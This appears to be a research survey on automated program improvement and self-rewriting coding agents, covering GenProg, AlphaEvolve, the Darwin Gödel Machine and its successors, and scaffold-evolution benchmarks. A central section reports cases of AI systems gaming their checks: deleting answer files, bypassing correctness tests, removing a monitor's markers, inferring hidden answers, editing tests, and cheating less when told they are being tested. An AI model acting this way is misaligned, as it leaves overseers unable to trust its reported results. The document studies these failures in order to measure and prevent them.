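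A coding agent's score also depends only indirectly on most of its scaffold. If a search tool returns the wrong file, for instance, the language model may search again and still solve the task. The fault then stays in the scaffold and may cause failures only after a later change removes whatever was compensating for it. Testing the tools individually would catch more of these faults than the final score does, although nobody has measured how quickly the effects of errors fade in an agent.

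### What happens in very long runs

Most experiments with evolving programs stop after about a hundred generations. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) reports some runs of up to a million generations. The task was to find a formula that fits the curve x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points.

Ten of the runs had 4,000 programs per generation. The best program typically improved more than a thousand times over several thousand generations, and was often still improving near the end. But the improvements became smaller and less frequent. In most runs, the average error ended up below 0.0001.

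In earlier runs on problems with true-or-false answers, by contrast, the population usually found a best possible answer quickly and then kept it for thousands of generations.

Much of this contrast comes from how the two tasks measure success. The error of a fitted curve can always get a little smaller, while a set of true-or-false answers can't improve once every answer is correct. An agent's benchmark score also has a maximum, which can hide further progress. A continuous measure such as running time has the opposite problem, because it can keep improving long after the gains have stopped mattering.

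The late improvements also came with enormous growth in program size. All ten runs stopped early because a program reached the limit of 15 million operations, although the curve's formula takes only about twenty symbols to write. The runs used the same 48 points to guide the search and to measure its progress, so the last small gains may not hold between those points.

*Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (Langdon, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a harder problem, predicting a chaotic series of numbers. Runs of up to 100,000 generations typically still produced hundreds of improvements in their later stages. The third prediction should therefore allow for gains that can shrink for a very long time without stopping, even when the kinds of edit never change.

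### Gains on working software

The 70-fold speedup of Bowtie2 is the most striking result in genetic improvement, but it is a poor guide to what repeated improvement would achieve. The speedup came from specialising the program for one kind of data, and a second round could not repeat that gain.

A case closer to self-improvement had a more sobering result. In *Improving a Parallel C++ Intel AVX-512 SIMD Linear Genetic Programming Interpreter* (2025), Langdon used Magpie, a genetic improvement tool, to speed up the core of GPengine, which also evolves programs. Magpie made five runs on a 310-line version of the code and five on a 114-line version, each with 100,000 steps. All ten runs ended with the same three edits, which together reduced the number of instructions executed by about 2 percent.

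By comparison, Langdon had spent a week rewriting the code by hand to use a processor feature that handles 64 numbers at once. The rewritten and tuned code ran 3.9 times as fast as the previous version. Magpie could draw on the manual for that feature, which covers nearly 5,000 functions, and on the history of Langdon's changes, but its best solution used none of this material. This fits the third prediction. The automated search quickly ran out of improvements it could reach, and a person got much further by redesigning the program.

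Magpie tested its edits on four tiny programs with 64 inputs each. Langdon also worked out why each edit was correct. One edit replaced "equals" with "is at least" in a test for the division operation, which is safe because division has the highest code number of the four operations. The other two removed a clean-up step from routines that only the multiplication code uses, and that code discards the unwanted data itself.

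All three edits are correct for every input, but they depend on the rest of the program staying as it is. If someone added a fifth operation with a higher number, the program would treat it as division. A patch can therefore pass every possible test of the current program and still cause a fault after a later change. This is a particular risk for an agent that keeps rewriting its own code.

Evolved code has nevertheless lasted in real projects. In their 2019 workshop report, Langdon and colleagues say that the owners of BarraCUDA, which matches DNA sequences on graphics processors, accepted evolved code and now maintain it in the usual way. The same is true of RNAfold, which predicts how RNA molecules fold. This evidence is more convincing than a good result on a few held-out inputs, because people use these programs on their own data. But Langdon and colleagues don't report how much of the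 original speedup those users get.

### Edits proposed by language models

Prophet learned to try likely patches first, and a language model goes further by proposing mostly likely edits. In *Enhancing Genetic Improvement Mutations Using Large Language Models* (2023), Brownlee, Callan and colleagues compared edits by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, with standard edits on JCodec, a Java video library. They requested 1,000 edits of each kind. With the most successful of three prompts, 292 of GPT-3.5's edits passed the tests, compared with 166 of the best standard kind, which inserts an early exit at random.

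However, the model often repeated edits. Without duplicates, it had 154 passing edits and the random method had 161. In a search for faster code, the model's best patch saved 395 milliseconds, while the best patch made of random copies, deletions, replacements and swaps saved 508. The model did find more than twice as many smaller improvements as that method.

*Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement* (Brownlee, Callan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to five Java projects. On average, 77 percent of GPT-3.5's edits passed the tests, compared with 12 percent of standard edits, though again fewer of GPT-3.5's were unique. Mistral, a smaller model, had a pass rate of only 31 percent but found the largest speedup in three of the five projects. So a high pass rate did not reliably lead to larger gains. One likely reason is that the safest way to pass the tests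 is to rewrite code without changing much.

Current models are far stronger, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. There is little evidence about how today's agents optimise code in everyday work. *An Empirical Taxonomy of Mutation Patterns in Performance-Improving Pull Requests* (Dovhoshliubnyi, 2026) reports that fewer than 1 percent of 33,596 changes that coding agents proposed to software projects were meant to improve performance.

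Language models greatly raise the share of proposed changes that are correct, and they can write new code, which GenProg and Magpie cannot. But they do not make the tests stricter, and they can do little about a score that stays the same when the program gets slightly better or worse.

### AlphaEvolve and the limits of one component

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known system that combines language models with evolutionary search. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change and writes code to score the results. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits based on earlier versions and their scores, and the best versions become the starting points for further edits. In tests on two mathematical problems, removing the evolutionary search or using only a small model made the results worse.

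One of the programs that AlphaEvolve improved is used to train Gemini itself. Training involves multiplying huge tables of numbers, which the software has to divide into blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the blocks, which made the multiplication routine 23 percent faster on average than it was with the rule Google's experts had written. Gemini's total training time fell by 1 percent.

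This task avoids most of the problems that repair researchers have found, and its results are easier to judge than those of most changes to an agent's scaffold would be. The rule determines how the work is divided but not what is calculated, so a bad rule could make training slower but not wrong. The researchers measured speed directly on real chips. They used half of the table sizes they had collected to guide the search and kept the other half to test whether the rule generalised.

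Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, explains how a 23 percent speedup can save only 1 percent of the time. If a component takes up a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new total time = (1 − f) + f / s

With s = 1.23 and a new total of 0.99, f comes to about 5.3 percent. (This treats the average speedup as if it applied evenly to all the time spent in the routine.) If AlphaEvolve could make the same routine another 23 percent faster in every round, the total savings would be:

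| Rounds | Training time saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 4.7% |
| unlimited | 5.3% |

Each round saves 81 percent as much as the one before, even though the search is just as successful every time. Gains can therefore shrink simply because the improved component makes up a smaller share of the total each round.

The effect on the next round of self-improvement is smaller still. If a new model takes 200 days to develop, including 100 days of training, the new rule saves one day, or 0.5 percent of the cycle. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that the feedback loop takes months.

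AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, another important routine, by 32 percent, and found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The scheduling gain first appeared in a simulator, and measurements after deployment confirmed it. AlphaEvolve reduced the time needed to optimise such routines from months of expert work to days of automated experiments. This shorter optimisation time may matter more for self-improvement than the 1 percent gain, because it speeds up the engineering as well as the training.

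Later systems have made the search more efficient. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released in 2025, found a record solution to a problem of packing circles into a square after about 150 proposals.

Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to a small factor only as long as most of the process stays the same. If every part of training became 23 percent faster, the total time would fall by 19 percent, and further rounds could be just as effective. If AI made nine-tenths of all research work ten times as fast, research as a whole would go 5.3 times as fast, and the remaining tenth would take up more than half of the total time. Even infinitely fast AI could then speed up the whole process only tenfold, unless it also took over some of the remaining tenth.

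The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. A training method that gets a better model from the same computation would not count as a faster component, but it could improve every later round of the search.

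## Case reports of programs that satisfied the checker and missed the goal

AlphaEvolve's rule for dividing up multiplications could change how fast Gemini trained but not what the chips calculated, so a better score was nearly always a real gain. Other automated searches have lacked that protection, and in several well-documented incidents a program got an excellent score without doing what its developers wanted.

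### Loopholes in GenProg's tests

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. Three involve program repair. In one, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers wrongly. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no elements out of order.

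In another experiment, researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly scored perfectly, but the researchers found that they were still broken. One variant had deleted the answer files. The scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare with, so the deletion raised every other variant's score too.

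A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time. In all three cases, the researchers changed the score or banned the behaviour and eventually got working repairs.

### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do AI calculations on graphics chips. The system accepted a kernel as correct if its output matched that of PyTorch, a standard AI programming library, within a tolerance, and then searched for faster versions. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that the system had matched or beaten PyTorch's speed on 186 of 250 tasks. The median speedup on those tasks was 1.52 times, but some operations had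 speedups of 50 times or more.

Outsiders tried but failed to verify the speedups. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they bypassed the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that, within four days of the announcement, Sakana confirmed its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Stanford's *KernelBench v0.1*, by the developers of the benchmark Sakana had used, describes a similar pattern, in which a kernel computes nothing but passes because of how the evaluation code reuses memory.

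Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, later said the real gains were closer to 10 to 100 percent, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The original median gain of 52 percent lies within that range, so the flaw may have affected mainly the largest speedups. False results should be most common there, because a kernel that skips the work can run faster than any kernel that does it, and a search for speed will rank it first.

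Sakana then built a stricter benchmark. The paper describing it, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reports that kernels could pass the old benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Other researchers still have to screen the kernels Sakana published. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reviews the supposedly correct kernels for each task for gaming, starting with the fastest and stopping at the first one that passes. The CUDA Engineer also used its own archive of kernels as examples for new tasks, so one false success could have influenced later kernels.

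### The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine normally rewrites its agents' code to raise their scores on coding benchmarks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a separate run meant to produce an agent that prevented a fault in its language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input was very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without using the tool. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

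To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added special markers to the log whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated the format and invented the result. Each version of the agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for inventing no tool use and one for using tools in every call to the model.

Over 150 rounds, one version scored 1.67 without gaming the check. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had stopped writing the markers that the check looked for, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the check had nothing to detect. The developers had hidden the checking code from the agent because it did this more often when it could see the code. They also kept a record of every edit, which shows how the agent got its perfect score.

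An acceptance gate that only compared scores would have accepted the version that disabled the check. The edit may not have been a deliberate evasion, since a comment in the new code describes it as a switch to a more structured log format, which a programmer might make for tidiness.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This is an open problem in AI safety, and it stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about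 $18,000.

The researchers kept the correct answers on a separate server that returned only scores. The agents nevertheless raised their scores in four ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They exploited patterns in the data. For example, the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often the right one.
- They tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built on it.
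- They inferred some of the hidden answers from changes in the score.
- On coding problems, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, bypassing both models.

When the researchers patched the set-up, the agents found new workarounds. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten in hundreds of hours of work.

The researchers therefore ran the main search on a dataset of chat responses, which was harder to game, and kept the mathematics and coding data to test the finished methods. The best method worked on both, and another worked on mathematics but not on coding, which suggests that the agents had found real improvements. However, one method that had scored 0.78 gained only half a point when the researchers tried it in Anthropic's production training system, which is within the noise. They suspect they had not adapted it well enough.

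Wen and colleagues had set aside harder questions to expose shortcuts in mathematics and coding, but the shortcuts worked on those questions too. Ordinary held-out data would not have exposed them either.

### Overfitting and tampering

The failures in these incidents are overfitting, where the check works but measures too little, and tampering, where the program interferes with the check or the data it relies on.

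| Incident | How the score rose | State of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting program | It returned an empty list | Working, but too weak |
| Deleted answer files | The scoring code had nothing to compare with | Broken for every variant |
| CUDA Engineer | Some kernels avoided the correctness check | Bypassed |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent stopped writing the markers | Unable to detect anything |
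| Anthropic's agents: data patterns and lucky seeds | Predictions fitted the particular dataset | Working, but too weak |
| Anthropic's agents: hidden answers | The agents inferred answers from scores | Working, but leaking answers |

Intent does not distinguish tampering with the checker from overfitting to its tests. A random edit can delete the answer files, and a language model can deliberately write a program that works only on the tests.

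Tampering can do far more damage in a long series of changes. In the earlier example, 17 percent of the patches that passed the tests were correct. If one accepted change breaks the gate so that everything passes, only 1 percent of the patches that pass after it are correct, the same share as among all proposals. Extra tests don't help if the same broken code runs them. Faulty changes also no longer lower the score, so selection stops favouring a version that undoes the damage.

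This matters most when the system can change the evaluator's code or anything that code depends on, as GenProg could when it patched PHP. A self-rewriting agent can easily end up in the same position, because its scaffold runs the tools and writes the logs that an evaluator may read.

Moving the evaluator's code out of the agent's reach is necessary but may not be enough. The Darwin Gödel Machine's hidden check relied on a log that the agent wrote. Anthropic ran its scoring on another machine, but the scores revealed some of the answers. A safer evaluator would record the agent's actions itself and limit how much each score reveals.

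### From anecdotes to rates

Case reports can't show how often these failures happen. Lehman and colleagues chose surprising stories from 90 submissions, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. But researchers may also have missed many cases, because a 3 percent gain might not raise suspicion the way a sudden perfect score or a hundredfold speedup from the same flaw would.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often agents violate the specification to pass tests. Its tasks come from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, with the tests changed to contradict the written task, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. In some tasks, one test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In others, two tests expect different results from the same input. The agent's instructions are to stop and report faulty tests,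 and not to modify them, so an agent that follows the instructions scores zero.

GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected a wrong value and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. The difference may be partly because a wrong value can look like a requirement that the issue failed to mention, which is a real problem in SWE-bench. On LiveCodeBench's shorter exercises, GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks whose tests expected a wrong value. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that treated the test inputs as special cases.

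The rates depended heavily on the set-up. With contradictory tests on SWE-bench, letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average rate from 33 to 38 percent. Letting them stop and call for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Making the tests read-only prevented agents from editing them but not from writing special cases. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks. A self-rewriting agent typically gets repeated feedback and has nobody to call, conditions that raised the rate in these experiments.

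Detection was also unreliable. Language models that monitored the agents caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

*ImpossibleBench* measures what agents do when there is no honest way to pass, so its rates don't apply to ordinary work. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined how often agents have an opportunity to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, they audited 1,968 tasks from five agent benchmarks and found that current models could game the checks on 323 (16 percent).

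Rates of cheating vary widely among newer models. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's reward hacking rates on impossible coding problems as 37.5 and 20.0 percent under two conditions, the lowest of the models compared. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises results from 25 scenarios, published in December 2026 by the AI safety firm Gray Swan. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. However, Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, and its examples include an agent that freed up storage space by deleting a file another team was using.

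### Models that side with the grader

A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims for a high score behave the same way as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

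The researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a coding task and keeping an explicit promise. The researchers used documents to convey the grader's preference because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

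They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version already broke its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it learned from the documents, so the documents did not teach it to break promises. They showed that it would usually keep its promises if it believed the grader wanted it to.

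In a separate set of 14 coding evaluations, o3 also tended to side more with the grader as training went on, though the trend varied in strength. These results come from one older model without safety training, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in released models. In a related experiment, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on tasks with exploitable checks became willing to tamper with its own reward.

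GenProg could exploit a loophole only if a random edit happened to do so, whereas a model that takes its grader into account can search for loopholes. An agent that rewrites only its scaffold doesn't change its model's tendency to search for them, but a system that trains its successor on scores might strengthen that tendency.

Models may also cheat less when they know they are being tested, which would make measured rates too low. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick and tentative experiment in which a line was added to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent.

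Evolution can produce a similar effect without any understanding. In another story that Lehman and colleagues collected, the researcher Charles Ofria tested mutated digital organisms in isolation and removed any that reproduced faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's fixed inputs, then reproduced faster outside the test. Varying the inputs helped only partly. Ofria solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates along each family line and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to judge its changes partly by its everyday work, where there is no separate test to recognise.

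## Experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that rewrites its own code can become better at completing the tasks people give it or better at improving itself. Recursive self-improvement requires the agent to get better at improving itself, but most experiments measure only how well it completes tasks. The main experiments, from STOP in 2023 to ELITE in November 2026, have kept the language model's weights fixed and changed only the scaffold, so the model's abilities limit how much these systems can improve.

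### STOP and SICA

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, measured an improver directly. Their starting improver is a short program that takes another program and a function for scoring it. It asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. Since an improver is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. Its score is the average score of the programs it produces:

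score of improver I = average of u(I(u, s)) over a set of tasks

Here s is the starting program for a task and u is the function that scores it. In each round, the current improver rewrites itself to raise this average.

The task was to find a hidden rule from examples, some of which had wrong labels. The improver's average score on new instances of the task rose over three rounds with GPT-4 but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then tested a successful GPT-4 improver on five other problems. It beat the original improver on each, by 1.5 to 54 points.

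GPT-4 had therefore written a program that was better at improving other programs. Zelikman and colleagues warn that it might not be better at improving itself. They also had a tampering problem much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers. When they wrote limits on resource use into the improver's own instructions, later versions deleted them, so the researchers moved the limits into the description of the scoring function.

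*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a coding agent that edits its own Python code. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions and writes the next one. Benchmark results count for half of a version's score, and low cost and speed for a quarter each. Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA went from solving 17 percent of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks to solving 53 percent.

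Some of that rise was luck, because 53 percent was the highest of 16 scores, and a score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points. The version just before the top-scoring one solved only 27 percent. The first four versions averaged 17.5 percent and the last seven 44.6 percent, which suggests a real gain of about 27 points instead of 36. That is still a large improvement, and much of it came from sensible changes, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of overwriting all of it.

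In a second run, on mathematics and science questions, SICA hardly improved. Its starting version averaged 76 percent, while o3-mini, one of the models it used, scored 87 and 79 percent on the two sets of questions without any scaffold. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the scaffold interrupted the model's own reasoning. Neither run shows whether SICA got better at improving its own code, because that would require a comparison with an improver that stayed the same.

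### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, made that comparison. On SWE-bench Verified, their system works as follows:

1. An archive starts with a single agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises a version's chance of selection and existing children lower it, but every version keeps some chance.
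3. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes one new feature.
4. The parent writes this feature into its own code, which creates a child.
5. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts another 50, and the strongest versions attempt 140 more.
6. Every child that still works joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Unlike GenProg, the system does not compare scores to decide whether to keep a new version. The score affects only how often a version becomes a parent. A change that lowers the score can therefore survive and prove useful later, and the best agent's lineage included two such drops.

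A run of 80 rounds took about two weeks. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. The best agent could edit single passages of a file, make several attempts at a task and use a model to choose the best attempt. Self-editing was risky, since only 51 percent of the agents it produced could still edit code.

On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search. On the full benchmark, which includes those 50, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The gain was larger on the tasks used for selection (24 points, compared with 16.5 overall), as the first prediction implies, but selection does not explain most of the improvement.

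Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it switched off:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

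The third row matters most for recursive self-improvement. When the first agent made every change, the system still achieved about 60 percent of the full gain, so that part did not require the agent to get better at making changes. The remaining 10 or 11 points are some of the best evidence that a self-rewriting agent has become better at rewriting itself.

This evidence is limited because Zhang and colleagues don't report repeated runs of the reduced systems, though three runs of the full system on Polyglot had a standard deviation of only 2.3 points. The last row also shows how much depends on the archive. The agents in that run improved themselves too, but one bad change held back every agent after it.

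The improvements carried over better to some new settings than to others. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench raised the score on 200 SWE-bench tasks from 19.0 to 59.5 percent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search. It also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2 to 28.9 percent, although that search had never used Polyglot. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0 to 24.5 percent.

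That scaffold also did little for other models on Polyglot itself, adding just over 1 point with each of two Claude models. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation, but it seems that the starting scaffold was simply a poor fit for o3-mini, the model used for the Polyglot tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 32.0 percent with the starting scaffold, more than o3-mini achieved after evolution.

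The Darwin Gödel Machine uses fixed rules to decide which versions of itself to keep and which to modify next. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor that can also edit its own improvement procedure. Without being told to, the successor added code to track its performance and pass on knowledge to later versions. These additions clearly changed the improvement procedure, but their presence in the code does not show how much they helped.

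### Judging a version by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that scores well on coding tasks is also good at rewriting itself, because rewriting is a coding task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from the Saudi university KAUST, instead rates each version by the results of all its descendants as well as its own.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. At each step, the system either tests an existing version on one more task or creates a new version. To choose a parent, it adds up the successes and failures of each version and its descendants, and draws a random number from a distribution with the mean

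(1 + successes) / (2 + successes + failures)

The version with the highest draw becomes the parent. Draws vary more around the mean when a version has fewer results, so versions with little evidence can still be chosen.

Suppose version A solves 14 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 24 of 60, while version B solves 10 of 20 and its descendants solve 44 of 60. A has the better score, but the success rate for A and its descendants combined is 0.475, compared with 0.675 for B and its descendants, so the system almost always picks B. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate the original Gödel machine. In practice, the system estimates it from a limited number of tasks.

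The scores of an agent's descendants are better evidence of how well it improves code than its own score, but they are still indirect. Children inherit most of their parent's code, so an agent that solves tasks well but is mediocre at editing code will also have successful descendants. The amount by which the children outscore their parent would be a better measure of the parent's editing skill.

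The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps this selection rule but changes the evidence the agent uses for each edit. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt, which might be an accident. The new system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or an attempt at the same task by a version from another branch. Liu and colleagues compared it with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 task evaluations for each system. On 60 Polyglot tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8 to 77.9 percent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2 percent.

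Both gains shrank on other benchmarks. On tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the unmodified scaffold scored 16.7 percent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's scaffold 13.3 percent, and the Mendel Gödel Machine's 26.7 percent. On a multilingual version of SWE-bench, their scores were 41.7, 43.3 and 55.0 percent, respectively. The Mendel Gödel Machine thus kept about a quarter to a third of its 42-point gain, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine kept almost none of its gain.

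Scaffolds carried over better to other models. The Mendel Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine each evolved a scaffold with Qwen on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the same tasks, the Mendel scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45.0 to 75.0 percent, and the Huxley scaffold raised it to 70.0 percent. The gains therefore do not come from tricks that work only with Qwen, but the changes may still suit only those tasks.

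Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the high cost limited them to few runs, and their results suggest that chance could have moved scores by several points. For example, without comparisons between branches, the Mendel Gödel Machine still had a source of evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine lacked, but it scored lower on Polyglot, at 74.6 percent.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026) provide more reliable numbers in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. They ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule 12 times in each of four settings and tested the chosen scaffolds on tasks not used in the search. The table gives the averages on these tasks. The third column is the best of 96 early versions, each one or two edits away from the original.

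| Model and benchmark | Original scaffold | Best early version | After the full search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 85.1% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 60.6% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 82.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 24.2% | 25.7% |

The gains of 4 to 7 points are modest but probably real. Two edits were enough to achieve between 40 and 70 percent of each gain, so the long search helped, but less than its length might suggest. Darzi and colleagues measured only how well the scaffolds solved tasks. The held-out tasks also came from the same benchmark as the tasks used for selection, which is an easier test than using a different benchmark.

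### When evolution loses to repeated attempts

An evolved scaffold may score higher only because it makes more attempts at each task, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent does. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) therefore compared scaffold evolution with plain repeated attempts on an equal budget. The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In AHE, the evolution method tested, a separate agent reads logs of earlier attempts and rewrites the scaffold. This editing agent stays the same, so the experiment could find a better solver but not a better editor.

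One experiment used 45 tasks for evolution, 10 for choosing a version and 34 for the final test. On the 34 unseen tasks, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 63.3 to 64.5 percent, GPT-5.4 stayed at 72.1 percent, and GPT-5.4 mini fell from 54.4 to 53.0 percent. The average was 63.2 percent both before and after evolution. The experiment could have missed a small gain because it had so few test tasks that one extra success across two runs adds 1.5 points. But the results make it unlikely that evolution produced gains as large as those studies often report on the tasks used to select versions.

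Two other experiments used all 89 tasks both for evolution and for the final scores, and allowed each method up to five attempts or rounds. For the results in the last column, the agents received test results, and a task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
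| Five attempts, each building on the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold adapted to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Evolution across all tasks was the least effective use of the budget. Without test results, it lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3 to 69.7 percent. With test results, the finished scaffold solved 69.7 percent of tasks on a single attempt, 2 points more than the original scaffold, so most of the gain to 79.0 percent came from having five attempts.

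The comparison somewhat understates the value of evolution, because a better scaffold can be reused without repeating the search, whereas repeated attempts need the same additional compute for every new task. An engineer with thousands of similar tasks might reasonably run a long search to gain a few points. But this advantage depends on the scaffold working on new tasks, which it didn't do here.

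Wang and colleagues then got very different results with video games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Scores measure how efficiently a player finishes each level compared with people. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.3 on 25 games with a fixed scaffold. It averaged 59.3 when it could revise its memory while playing, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and other parts of its scaffold. Each set-up had the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra improved from 21.1 to 38.2.

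The agents wrote tools for tasks such as comparing two images of the game or marking routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The gains were smaller on five other long games and simulations from a separate benchmark, where Claude's score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4's from 45.9 to 49.8.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to what limits the agent in each setting. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks, and the model's own reasoning probably causes many of the remaining failures. The games are unfamiliar and leave much more room for improvement. A good tool can help for hundreds of moves. The games also give detailed feedback throughout, while a Terminal-Bench task gives only a pass or fail at the end.

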